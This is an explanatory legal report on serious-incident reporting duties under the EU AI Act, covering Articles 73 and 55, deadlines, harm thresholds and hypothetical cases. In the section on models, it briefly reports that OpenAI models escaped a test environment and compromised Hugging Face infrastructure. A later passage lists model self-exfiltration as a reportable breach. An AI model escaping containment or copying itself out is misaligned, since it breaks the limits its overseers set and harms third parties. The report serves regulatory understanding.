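# Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act: high-risk systems and systemic-risk general-purpose models

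## The two reporting duties and when each applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. Much of the Act covers what a company must do before it sells an AI product, such as managing risks and arranging for human oversight, but two articles require companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to report them to national authorities. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI.

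The two duties are easy to confuse because both articles use the term "serious incident", but they cover different things and start at different times. As of December 2026, only the duty for models has any practical effect. The duty for high-risk systems formally applies, but on the best reading of the Act, no company has to file a report under it yet.

### Systems and models

A model is the trained core of an AI product, and a system is the product that people use. The Act's preamble, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page reproduces, describes models as essential components that become systems only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

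A large language model that can draft letters, translate contracts and summarise reports is a general-purpose model. If a software firm connects that model to a page where applicants upload their CVs, sets it to rank them, and sells the result to employers, the CV sorter is a high-risk system because of what employers use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring and the scoring of exams.

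A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas of use, one of which includes hiring. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that is part of a product covered by those laws, such as a surgical robot, can also be high-risk. Article 55 covers only the minority of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class the Act defines by capability and reach.

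Both reporting duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act as it now stands, defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for payment or for free. In the hiring example, the AI company is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the CV sorter. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Deployers have a smaller part in reporting. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

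Supervision follows the same split. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, supervise AI systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Under Article 3, every reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of certain systems as well, including many whose provider also made the underlying model, and redirected reports about those systems to the AI Office.

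### The duties side by side

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities of the country where it occurred. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

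| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of the system | The provider of the model |
| About what | Any serious incident | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
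| Since when | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, from 2 August 2027 |

The term "serious incident" fits the duty for high-risk systems better than the duty for general-purpose models. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to one of four kinds of harm, from death to damage to the environment, and does not mention models. The Commission acknowledges this in its draft guidance, which covers only the high-risk duty in Article 73. For the model duty, it refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice and to separate guidelines on general-purpose models.

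### Models: a duty since August 2025

Article 55 belongs to Chapter V of the Act, which started to apply on 2 August 2025. The law firm Arendt notes that Article 101, which provides for fines on model providers, did not start to apply on that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. For the year in between, model providers had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so.

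For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, the obligations begin on 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's answers and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a review of the amended dates by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The cut-off applies to each model separately, so a developer that released one systemic-risk model in spring 2025 and another in spring 2026 must already report incidents involving the newer model, but does not have to report incidents involving the older one until August 2027. Leading developers replace their models often, so the transition probably matters less each month.

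The AI Office has already received information about incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail about recent incidents.

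### High-risk systems: a duty that binds nobody yet

The timetable for Article 73 is harder to read, because it depends on two parts of the Act that have different dates.

Article 73 is in Chapter IX, as AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, notes in its guide to the article. Chapter IX applies from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The Digital Omnibus did not change that date. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most obligations of their providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

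The legislators gave practical reasons. Technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were both late. The Future of Privacy Forum found in late July 2026 that only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified their single points of contact, almost a year after the deadline for designating authorities. Three more had notified theirs provisionally.

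Before the Omnibus, few people had reason to worry about the two sets of dates, because the reporting rules and the classification rules for Annex III systems were due to start on the same day. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules.

Article 73 almost certainly has no effect until Article 6 applies. It binds providers of "high-risk AI systems", and a system gets that legal status only from Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III.

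Even if the CV sorter already counted as high-risk, Article 73 would not apply to it, because of the rule in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market. As amended, that rule applies the regulation, apart from the prohibitions in Article 5, to high-risk systems launched before the start date of Chapter III only if their design changes significantly from that date on. The start date is December 2027, so every high-risk system on the market today was launched before it. The rule therefore answers a literal reading on which the CV sorter's maker has owed reports since August 2026, because the legislators postponed three sections by name but not Chapter IX, and Annex III already lists hiring.

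Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" as if there were only one, but the parts of that chapter on the bodies that certify products have applied since August 2025. The amending law's preamble describes the cut-off as the date when the "relevant provisions" apply, which for high-risk systems can sensibly mean only the 2027 and 2028 dates.

The Commission has not explicitly confirmed this reading, but its published dates are consistent with it. Its timeline lists the rules authorities could enforce from August 2026: those on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy. High-risk systems appear under December 2027 and August 2028 instead. The Commission's question-and-answer page gives the same two dates for "the obligations" on high-risk systems. Neither page mentions Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*,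 from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, is the most explicit source. It gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates for the serious-incident reporting obligation itself. The bank cannot settle the meaning of an EU regulation, but it is a public authority telling firms when they will have to report.

The software firm therefore owes no report under Article 73 if the CV sorter is found today to have been discarding women's applications. Other EU reporting laws still apply. For example, a bank must notify its supervisor of a major IT incident under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, whether or not AI caused it.

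### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) will keep limiting the duty long after December 2027. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies customers already have. A provider that lawfully put one copy on the market before the start date may keep selling copies of the same design without new obligations. For example, a CV sorter launched in 2026 and sold unchanged to a new customer in 2030 would stay outside Article 73.

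A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet every obligation, including incident reporting. The meaning of "significant" will matter a great deal for software, which providers update often. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines that term as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This test is awkward for older systems because most of them will never have gone through such an assessment.

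For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary rather than open-ended. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A town council that bought a tool for assessing benefit claims in 2025 would have to comply by then. The Commission's question-and-answer page gives different dates, but the amended regulation prevails. The page still lists the pre-Omnibus cut-off for existing systems, 2 August 2026. For public authorities it lists 31 December 2030, which is the Act's deadline for AI components of the large-scale EU IT systems in Annex X.

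Early counts of Article 73 reports will be weak evidence of how often high-risk AI causes harm, because in 2028 the reports can come only from new or redesigned systems.

### The guidance, the templates and the Code

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on high-risk reporting by 2 August 2025 (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, none had appeared by late July 2026, and there is no sign of one since. Latvijas Banka's page, which already reflects the Omnibus dates, still lists the document as a draft.

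The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in bracketed dots, and an example meant for a paragraph on medical devices is missing. The Commission also postponed explaining how Article 73 fits with several other reporting laws. The passage on machinery is now out of date. It includes machinery among the products whose AI falls under Article 73, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery into the part of Annex I where Article 73 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

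The draft is not legally binding. Even a final version would only be the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means. Still, the draft is the best available evidence of how authorities are likely to read Article 73. The accompanying reporting form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is equally provisional, although it is labelled version 1.0.0. The Commission published a separate template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, three months after the reporting duty for those models began.

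Model providers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents, and a provider can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. The code gives less protection than a harmonised EU standard, which carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat a company that follows the standard as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no such presumption, although providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A signatory that fully follows Commitment 9 therefore has a good argument that it has met the reporting duty, but the AI Office could still disagree.

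## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. A provider can apply the definition as a series of questions, and a "no" to any of them ends the inquiry:

1. Did an incident or malfunction occur?
2. Was it an incident or malfunction of an AI system?
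3. Did it lead to harm, directly or indirectly?
4. Is that harm on the list in points (a) to (d)?

Any one of four kinds of harm is enough to make an event a serious incident. Point (a) covers death and serious harm to health, point (b) covers critical infrastructure, point (c) covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and point (d) covers property and the environment.

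The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition of "serious incident". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only changes to Article 3 are a new definition of "safety component" and two definitions of smaller companies. The European Commission's interpretation of the definition of "serious incident", in its draft guidance on Article 73, could still change. In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the Commission asked respondents whether they agreed with its examples of malfunctions, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption.

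### An incident or malfunction of an AI system

The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and nobody has to report an incident that is not serious. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction occurs when one of the system's functions does not work as intended, or when the system performs worse than its technical documentation states. The Commission tells providers not to distinguish strictly between the two terms. Its examples of both are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

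The threshold for a malfunction is low. Every classifier makes mistakes, so most providers of high-risk systems will have malfunctions every day. Publishing an error rate probably does not change this. If a provider states that its screening tool misses 3% of cases, and it misses exactly 3%, the tool has met its stated performance, but each miss is still a misclassification.

Neither of the Commission's descriptions clearly covers a system that does exactly what its provider intended but still harms someone. The OECD's incident framework, which the Commission wants to follow where possible, covers this case by including harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems. The Act's wording would allow the Commission to read "incident" equally broadly in the final guidance.

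The incident must also involve an AI system. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The system does not have to be high-risk at this stage. A customer-service chatbot can have a serious incident under Article 3(49), but its provider does not have to report it under Article 73, because that article binds only providers of high-risk systems.

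### Direct and indirect causes

The European Commission proposes a familiar legal test for causation. An incident or malfunction caused the harm if the harm, in the form it took, would probably not have occurred without it.

An AI system can cause harm indirectly, through a decision someone else makes. In the Commission's main example, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and the patient is harmed. In another, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and the doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The Commission also treats harm as indirect when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) concludes from such examples that the Commission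 envisions a broad duty to report.

This breadth makes sense for high-risk AI because many of these systems only advise a person who makes the final decision. If that person's decision broke the chain of causation, providers of advisory systems would almost never have to report anything.

The European Commission says causation should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and not where the incident results from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. For example, a physician who trusts a wrong analysis that the system gave with high confidence is making a foreseeable error, but one who uses a tool for adult chest scans on images of a child's knee probably is not. Much will depend on what the provider should have foreseen, and providers have an interest in treating their customers' mistakes as unforeseeable.

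Under Article 73(2), a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). A provider that waits for an investigation to prove causation will often report too late.

### How serious the harm must be

**Health.** Point (a) requires "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". One victim is enough. The European Commission took its list of serious harms largely from guidance on medical devices. It includes:

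- life-threatening illness or injury
- temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function
- hospitalisation, or a longer stay in hospital
- chronic disease, and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities
- harm to a foetus, and birth defects.

Medical or surgical treatment also counts if its purpose was to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. The list treats many harms that people recover from as "serious". For example, a broken wrist would probably qualify because it temporarily impairs a body function.

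**Critical infrastructure.** Point (b) covers "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Under that definition, critical infrastructure is any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for providing an essential service.

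The word "serious" excludes little, because the European Commission gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example, so whether a disruption qualifies depends mainly on whether it is "irreversible". The Commission reads that word more loosely than its literal meaning, which would exclude almost everything because engineers can eventually rebuild most things. It would consider whether operators must rebuild physical infrastructure, whether the event destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available, and whether essential records, such as patient data, are beyond reliable restoration. Contamination of water, soil or air also counts, as does the loss of a substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. The Commission expects an initial report by the two-day deadline even if the provider cannot yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible.

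**Property and the environment.** Point (d) requires "serious harm to property or the environment". For property, the main criterion in the European Commission's draft is whether the owner can still use the item for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Other factors include cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the item can be restored.

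The 5% threshold is odd because it depends on the price of the item. Damage to a €100 million ship would have to exceed €5 million, but a €40 kettle that stops working would meet the threshold. The Commission presumably does not want reports of such small losses. According to a footnote, assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. This gives providers some basis for not reporting trivial losses, but a minimum amount in euros would make the final guidance clearer.

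The Act does not define serious environmental harm either. The Commission refers to two existing directives, one on environmental liability and one on environmental crime. It takes four factors from the second: the prior condition of the affected environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends, and whether it is reversible. Reversibility is only one factor, so a chemical spill could still qualify even if the river recovers after several years.

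### Four invented events

An emergency service uses an AI system to rank incoming calls, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The system ranks a call about a man having a stroke as low priority. The dispatcher follows the ranking, the ambulance arrives 50 minutes late, and the man permanently loses his speech. This is a serious incident because the system's error led, through the dispatcher's decision, to the permanent loss of a body function, which is serious harm to health. A reasonable likelihood that faster treatment would have saved his speech is enough, even if doctors may never be certain.

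A day later the system makes the same mistake with a woman's call. This time the dispatcher notices her slurred speech, overrides the ranking and sends an ambulance at once. The woman spends two weeks in hospital. Hospitalisation is on the Commission's list, but she would have needed it for the stroke anyway. The malfunction caused no harm, so this is not a serious incident.

Suppose an AI system that manages the load on an electricity grid sends a wrong switching command that destroys a large transformer. The operator needs two years to replace it, and the region has to ration power until then. This is a serious incident under point (b), because the disruption is serious and the operator cannot readily replace the equipment. The destroyed transformer probably also satisfies point (d).

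In the last event, the grid system sends the same command, but the protective equipment disconnects the line before the transformer burns out. 200,000 households lose electricity for six hours, and afterwards everything works as before. The blackout is serious but not irreversible, so it does not meet point (b). If a patient at home died because a ventilator lost power, the event would be a serious incident under point (a).

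Even when an event meets this test, the provider may not have to report it under Article 73. The European Commission considers that other EU laws already require equivalent reports for AI systems in sectors such as electricity and water, so providers of those systems need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. A similar rule applies to medical devices. The provider of the grid system might therefore not have to report the destroyed transformer under Article 73, and the incident in the Commission's medical-imaging example might have to be reported only under medical-device law. If the final guidance keeps this view, point (b) will lead to few reports about the systems that run critical infrastructure.

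### Near misses

The woman's call is a near miss, an event that could have caused a serious incident but did not. Near misses fall outside Article 3(49) because it requires an incident that "leads to" harm. Other EU laws also cover potential harm. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires companies to report incidents that have caused severe operational disruption or are "capable of causing" it, and the EU's medical-device rules cover events that might have led to a patient's death. The legislators could have used similar wording in the AI Act but did not. When the European Commission explains which NIS2 incidents also count under the AI Act, it mentions only those that caused disruption.

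Neither "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73(2) nor "widespread infringements" in Article 73(3) appears to make near misses reportable. The "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73(2) concerns the link between the system and a harm that has already happened. Article 73(3) sets a short deadline for widespread infringements, which include conduct that is only likely to cause harm, but the Commission reads Article 73(3) as covering only events that are also serious incidents.

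The Commission's list of health harms blurs the strictest part of the boundary in practice. If a system gives a patient the wrong dose and doctors intervene to prevent organ damage, the list counts the intervention itself as serious harm, even though most people would call the event a lucky escape.

One good reason to require actual harm is that it limits the number of reports. The European Commission argues, in a passage on fundamental rights, that limiting the duty to serious incidents filters out information that authorities do not need to act on. Since a single misclassification can be a malfunction, a duty to report every event that might have caused harm could give small national authorities more reports than they can handle. Another reason is legal certainty, because authorities can fine a provider for failing to report, so the provider has to know when the duty applies. It is easier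 to establish that a person died than that a person could have died, which depends on how many other things one imagines going differently.

Excluding near misses from mandatory reporting delays warnings to the authorities. The Commission's first objective for Article 73 is an early-warning system that reveals dangerous patterns "at an early stage", yet the provider of the emergency-call system does not have to report until a man has lost his speech. If dispatchers had caught the same fault 30 times before that, the provider would not have had to report any of those cases. Safety research supports a broader approach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, in line with the safety science literature, but cautions that this definition may not be workable as it stands and that no consensus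 definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025.

Legislators could have limited the volume of reports by covering only events that might have caused death or another serious harm, as they did for medical devices, so the argument from volume is weaker than it looks. The argument from legal certainty is better. Device manufacturers manage with a "might have led" test, but they have decades of practice that a small firm selling recruitment or dispatch software lacks. The Act's threshold is defensible for a new duty backed by fines, but it makes Article 73 a poor early-warning system unless providers voluntarily report near misses.

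### The problem with models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only in terms of AI systems, so it is unclear what counts as one when Article 55 applies the term to models. Three readings are possible.

On a literal reading, a model provider has to report only when an AI system that contains its model has a serious incident. This would still cover many incidents, because people almost always use a model through a system. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user dies, the provider of the underlying model would have to report it, because the chatbot is an AI system. The literal reading leaves out model failures that happen before anyone has built the model into a system.

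A broader reading replaces "AI system" with "model" and keeps the rest of the definition. The Act's preamble supports this. *Recital 115* (European Commission) describes cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions. This one links the incident directly to the model, and its mention of development suggests that the duty can cover events before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt this reading, under which an incident or malfunction of a model counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in points (a) to (d). The Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run.

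According to the same AI Office guidelines, the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model parameters. Such exfiltration happens when someone steals the numbers that make up the trained model, or when the model copies itself out. These breaches count even if none of the four harms follows. The AI Office justifies this by citing model providers' separate duties to manage systemic risks and protect their models.

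Replacing "system" with "model" is the best way to make sense of Article 55, since the duty applies to model providers and the recital supports the change. Adding cybersecurity breaches is harder to justify. Theft of a model is not on the list in Article 3(49), and Recital 115 treats cybersecurity as a further obligation rather than a kind of serious incident, though the AI Office should plainly know about such thefts. A provider could reasonably challenge the addition in court. Until someone does, ignoring it would be risky, because the European Commission states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding.

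The Code of Practice follows the AI Office's broad approach but uses different words. Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories report when the "involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" a listed outcome, such as a serious cybersecurity breach. "Involvement" does not require a malfunction. If a model competently helps a criminal permanently shut down a power station, a lawyer could argue that it did not malfunction because it worked as designed, but it was certainly involved.

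However, the Code does not settle the legal question. Its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions of terms from Article 3, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach without any of the four harms is not a serious incident even under the Code. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Code's explicit five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

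The Commission's reporting template for models does not resolve the matter either. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the template's fields follow Commitment 9. According to act legal, providers must identify the model, describe the evidence of its involvement, and state the resulting harm and who suffered it. These fields imply that a model can have a serious incident, but a provider whose model has been stolen, with no known victim yet, must decide for itself what to write under "resulting harm".

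## Deciding whether an infringement of fundamental rights must be reported

Point (c) of Article 3(49) covers incidents and malfunctions that lead to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". This is usually the relevant point for hiring and credit-scoring tools, because they rarely injure anyone or damage property. It is also the hardest of the four points to apply, because the provider has to decide whether somebody has broken the law, whereas under points (a), (b) and (d) it looks for damage to people, infrastructure, property or nature.

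### What the words cover

Point (c) applies only when someone has breached a legal duty. A job applicant who thinks an employer treated her unfairly has no case under it unless someone had a duty to treat her differently. If that duty was breached, she does not also have to show that the breach is why she didn't get the job. The wording does not specify whose duty it must be. Often it will be the customer's, because an employer that uses a CV sorter owes applicants equal treatment, while the firm that made the software usually does not.

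The duty must also come from EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds EU institutions and national governments, so for private companies the duty will normally come from a directive or regulation. The most obvious candidates are the equality directives, which prohibit discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in work, education, healthcare, and goods and services, and discrimination based on sex in work and in goods and services. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, they cover only work. Directives bind companies through the national laws that implement them, so point (c) has to include breaches of those laws or it would miss almost all discrimination. Article 77 uses nearly the same wording as point (c) to describe the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and the version the EU adopted in July 2026 expressly includes the right to non-discrimination.

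The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also counts as a law intended to protect fundamental rights, because the Charter makes data protection one of those rights. *AI Act incident notification*, a 2024 legal commentary, treats the GDPR as such a law. Among other things, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

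Under these limits, a hiring tool that rejects everyone over 50 probably leads to an infringement, because the equality directives ban age discrimination in work but not in insurance. A health-insurance tool that refuses everyone over 70 therefore breaches none of them, although it might breach national law or the GDPR.

### The threshold in the draft guidance

Except in the case of death, points (a), (b) and (d) require the harm or disruption to be "serious". Point (c) does not contain the word, so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection is a serious incident.

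The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft guidance. It reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, so providers should read point (c) narrowly and report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives three examples:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, or who live in certain neighbourhoods
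- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, calls this one of the most innovative and challenging parts of the reporting obligation. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written on behalf of banks and brokers, rejects the Commission's examples and asks the Commission for objective criteria for "large scale", comparable to the 5% figure for property damage. It also notes that other parts of the draft seem to include single incidents. This complaint is fair, because one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, a loan refused over a wrong credit score, concerns a single applicant and so would not be reportable under the "large scale" threshold.

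The Commission's threshold has little support in the text, although some threshold is sensible because companies often breach the GDPR in small ways. The words "intended to protect fundamental rights" describe the purpose of a law and do not refer to the number of victims. The OECD based its definitions partly on the AI Act, but its "serious AI incident" requires a "serious breach" of such obligations. The EU's legislators could have added "serious" too. They also created a separate category of "widespread infringement", generally involving several countries, with a shorter deadline. This suggests that an ordinary point (c) incident can be smaller, although "large scale" could still mean many victims in one country.

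The requirement of scale also excludes some severe infringements that affect only one person. If a face-recognition system misidentifies a man and he spends three weeks in jail, few people would call the interference with his rights minor, but it is not large-scale. Under point (a), by contrast, a single broken wrist is probably enough to require a report.

The severity of an infringement can be judged without counting the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on assessing effects on fundamental rights. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numeric scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The advice is not official EU guidance, and impact assessments cover risks rather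 than incidents. Still, the final guidance on incident reporting could use a similar scale and require reports of infringements that are either very severe or widespread.

### A hiring tool that shortlists fewer women

Suppose a software firm launches a CV sorter in 2028, when Article 73 applies to it. Over three months, 100 employers use it to fill warehouse jobs that require a forklift licence. Each employer receives 60 applications from men and 40 from women. Overall, the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women. At the men's rate, 480 more women would have been shortlisted.

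With 10,000 applications, chance cannot explain a gap this large. But the gap does not prove discrimination either, and EU law has no fixed ratio at which a difference becomes unlawful. Under the equality directives, a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The firm therefore has to find out which criterion caused the gap, and whether employers can justify it. The same totals fit two very different explanations:

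| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Shortlisted | 1,800 (30%) | 720 (18%) |
| **Explanation A:** applicants with a licence | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of licence holders shortlisted | 60% | 60% |
| **Explanation B:** applicants with a licence | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of licence holders shortlisted | 60% | 36% |

(In both cases, the tool shortlists only licence holders.)

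Under explanation A, the tool treats licensed men and women alike, but fewer women have a licence. If the staff really drive forklifts, employers can probably justify the requirement, and there is nothing to report. If the staff never drive them, the employers may be discriminating. But the tool has only applied the criterion the employers chose, so it is doubtful that any "incident or malfunction" has occurred.

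Under explanation B, women do much worse than men with the same licence. Suppose the firm's engineers discover that the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks, which more women than men take to raise children. Few employers could justify that penalty for a warehouse job. The tool has behaved unexpectedly, which the Commission counts as an incident, and the result is very likely an infringement. Whether 480 women are a "large scale" is unclear, although the Commission's recruitment example suggests that they are.

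A single employer probably wouldn't notice. A typical employer would shortlist 18 men and 7 women, and with so few applicants the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the software firm can pool the results from all 100 employers, and only if it has access to them. AFME finds it unclear whether the large-scale threshold also applies to deployers. If it does, and each employer counts only its own applicants, none of them would have to alert the firm.

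The firm also needs to know which applicants are women. The ordinary data-protection rules apply to data on sex. Data on ethnic origin is harder to use because the GDPR gives it special protection. Article 4a, which the European Union added in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias. Deployers may now do the same, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

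The reporting deadline, normally 15 days, runs from the date the firm becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the firm sees the gap on 1 March, its engineers trace it to career breaks on 10 March, and its lawyers conclude on 24 March that employers have probably broken the law. The most sensible date is 10 March, because the firm then knows the facts that make an infringement likely. It can send an incomplete initial report while the lawyers work. The firm could argue that it became aware only on 24 March, because an infringement is part of what makes the incident serious, but using that date would reward firms for consulting their lawyers slowly. Waiting for a court to rule would be worse, since discrimination cases can take years.

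An infusion-pump manufacturer has an easier task. According to *AI Act incident notification*, the EU's medical-device rules define a serious incident by its actual or possible effects: death, serious deterioration in health, or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer may need a doctor's opinion on whether the pump harmed a patient, but it need not decide whether the hospital broke the law. The software firm has to judge its customers' legal position within days, although the customers hold most of the evidence about what the job requires, and its report would come close to accusing them of discrimination.

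A standard from equality law could make this easier. Under the directives, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. If the final guidance adopted this standard, the firm would have to report the facts under explanation B without first deciding whether each employer had a defence.

### When only rights infringements are reportable

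Two paragraphs of Article 73 of the EU AI Act limit reporting to infringements of fundamental rights (point (c)). Paragraph 9 applies to Annex III systems whose providers have "equivalent" reporting obligations under other EU laws. Paragraph 10 applies to medical devices and their safety components. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under medical-device law, and only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. They report these infringements to an authority that each country chooses for the purpose.

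Suppose an AI tool for detecting skin cancer works badly on dark skin, and several patients are diagnosed too late. The manufacturer would report the harm to those patients under medical-device law. If the unequal performance also leads to racial discrimination in healthcare, the manufacturer would have to report that separately under the AI Act.

The Act does not define "equivalent". According to *AI Act incident notification*, the term could refer to the procedure or to the seriousness of the events. In its draft, the European Commission interprets the term broadly, treating the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the NIS2 Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as equivalent, so paragraph 9 would cover AI in critical infrastructure and much of finance.

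This reading leaves gaps, because those laws are mainly about keeping services and computer systems running. If an AI system in a power grid sends a wrong command that badly burns a technician but doesn't interrupt anyone's supply, the operator might have nothing to report under the two directives. The provider would not have to report it under Article 73 either, because a burn is not a rights infringement. Workplace-safety law might still require a report, but to a different authority.

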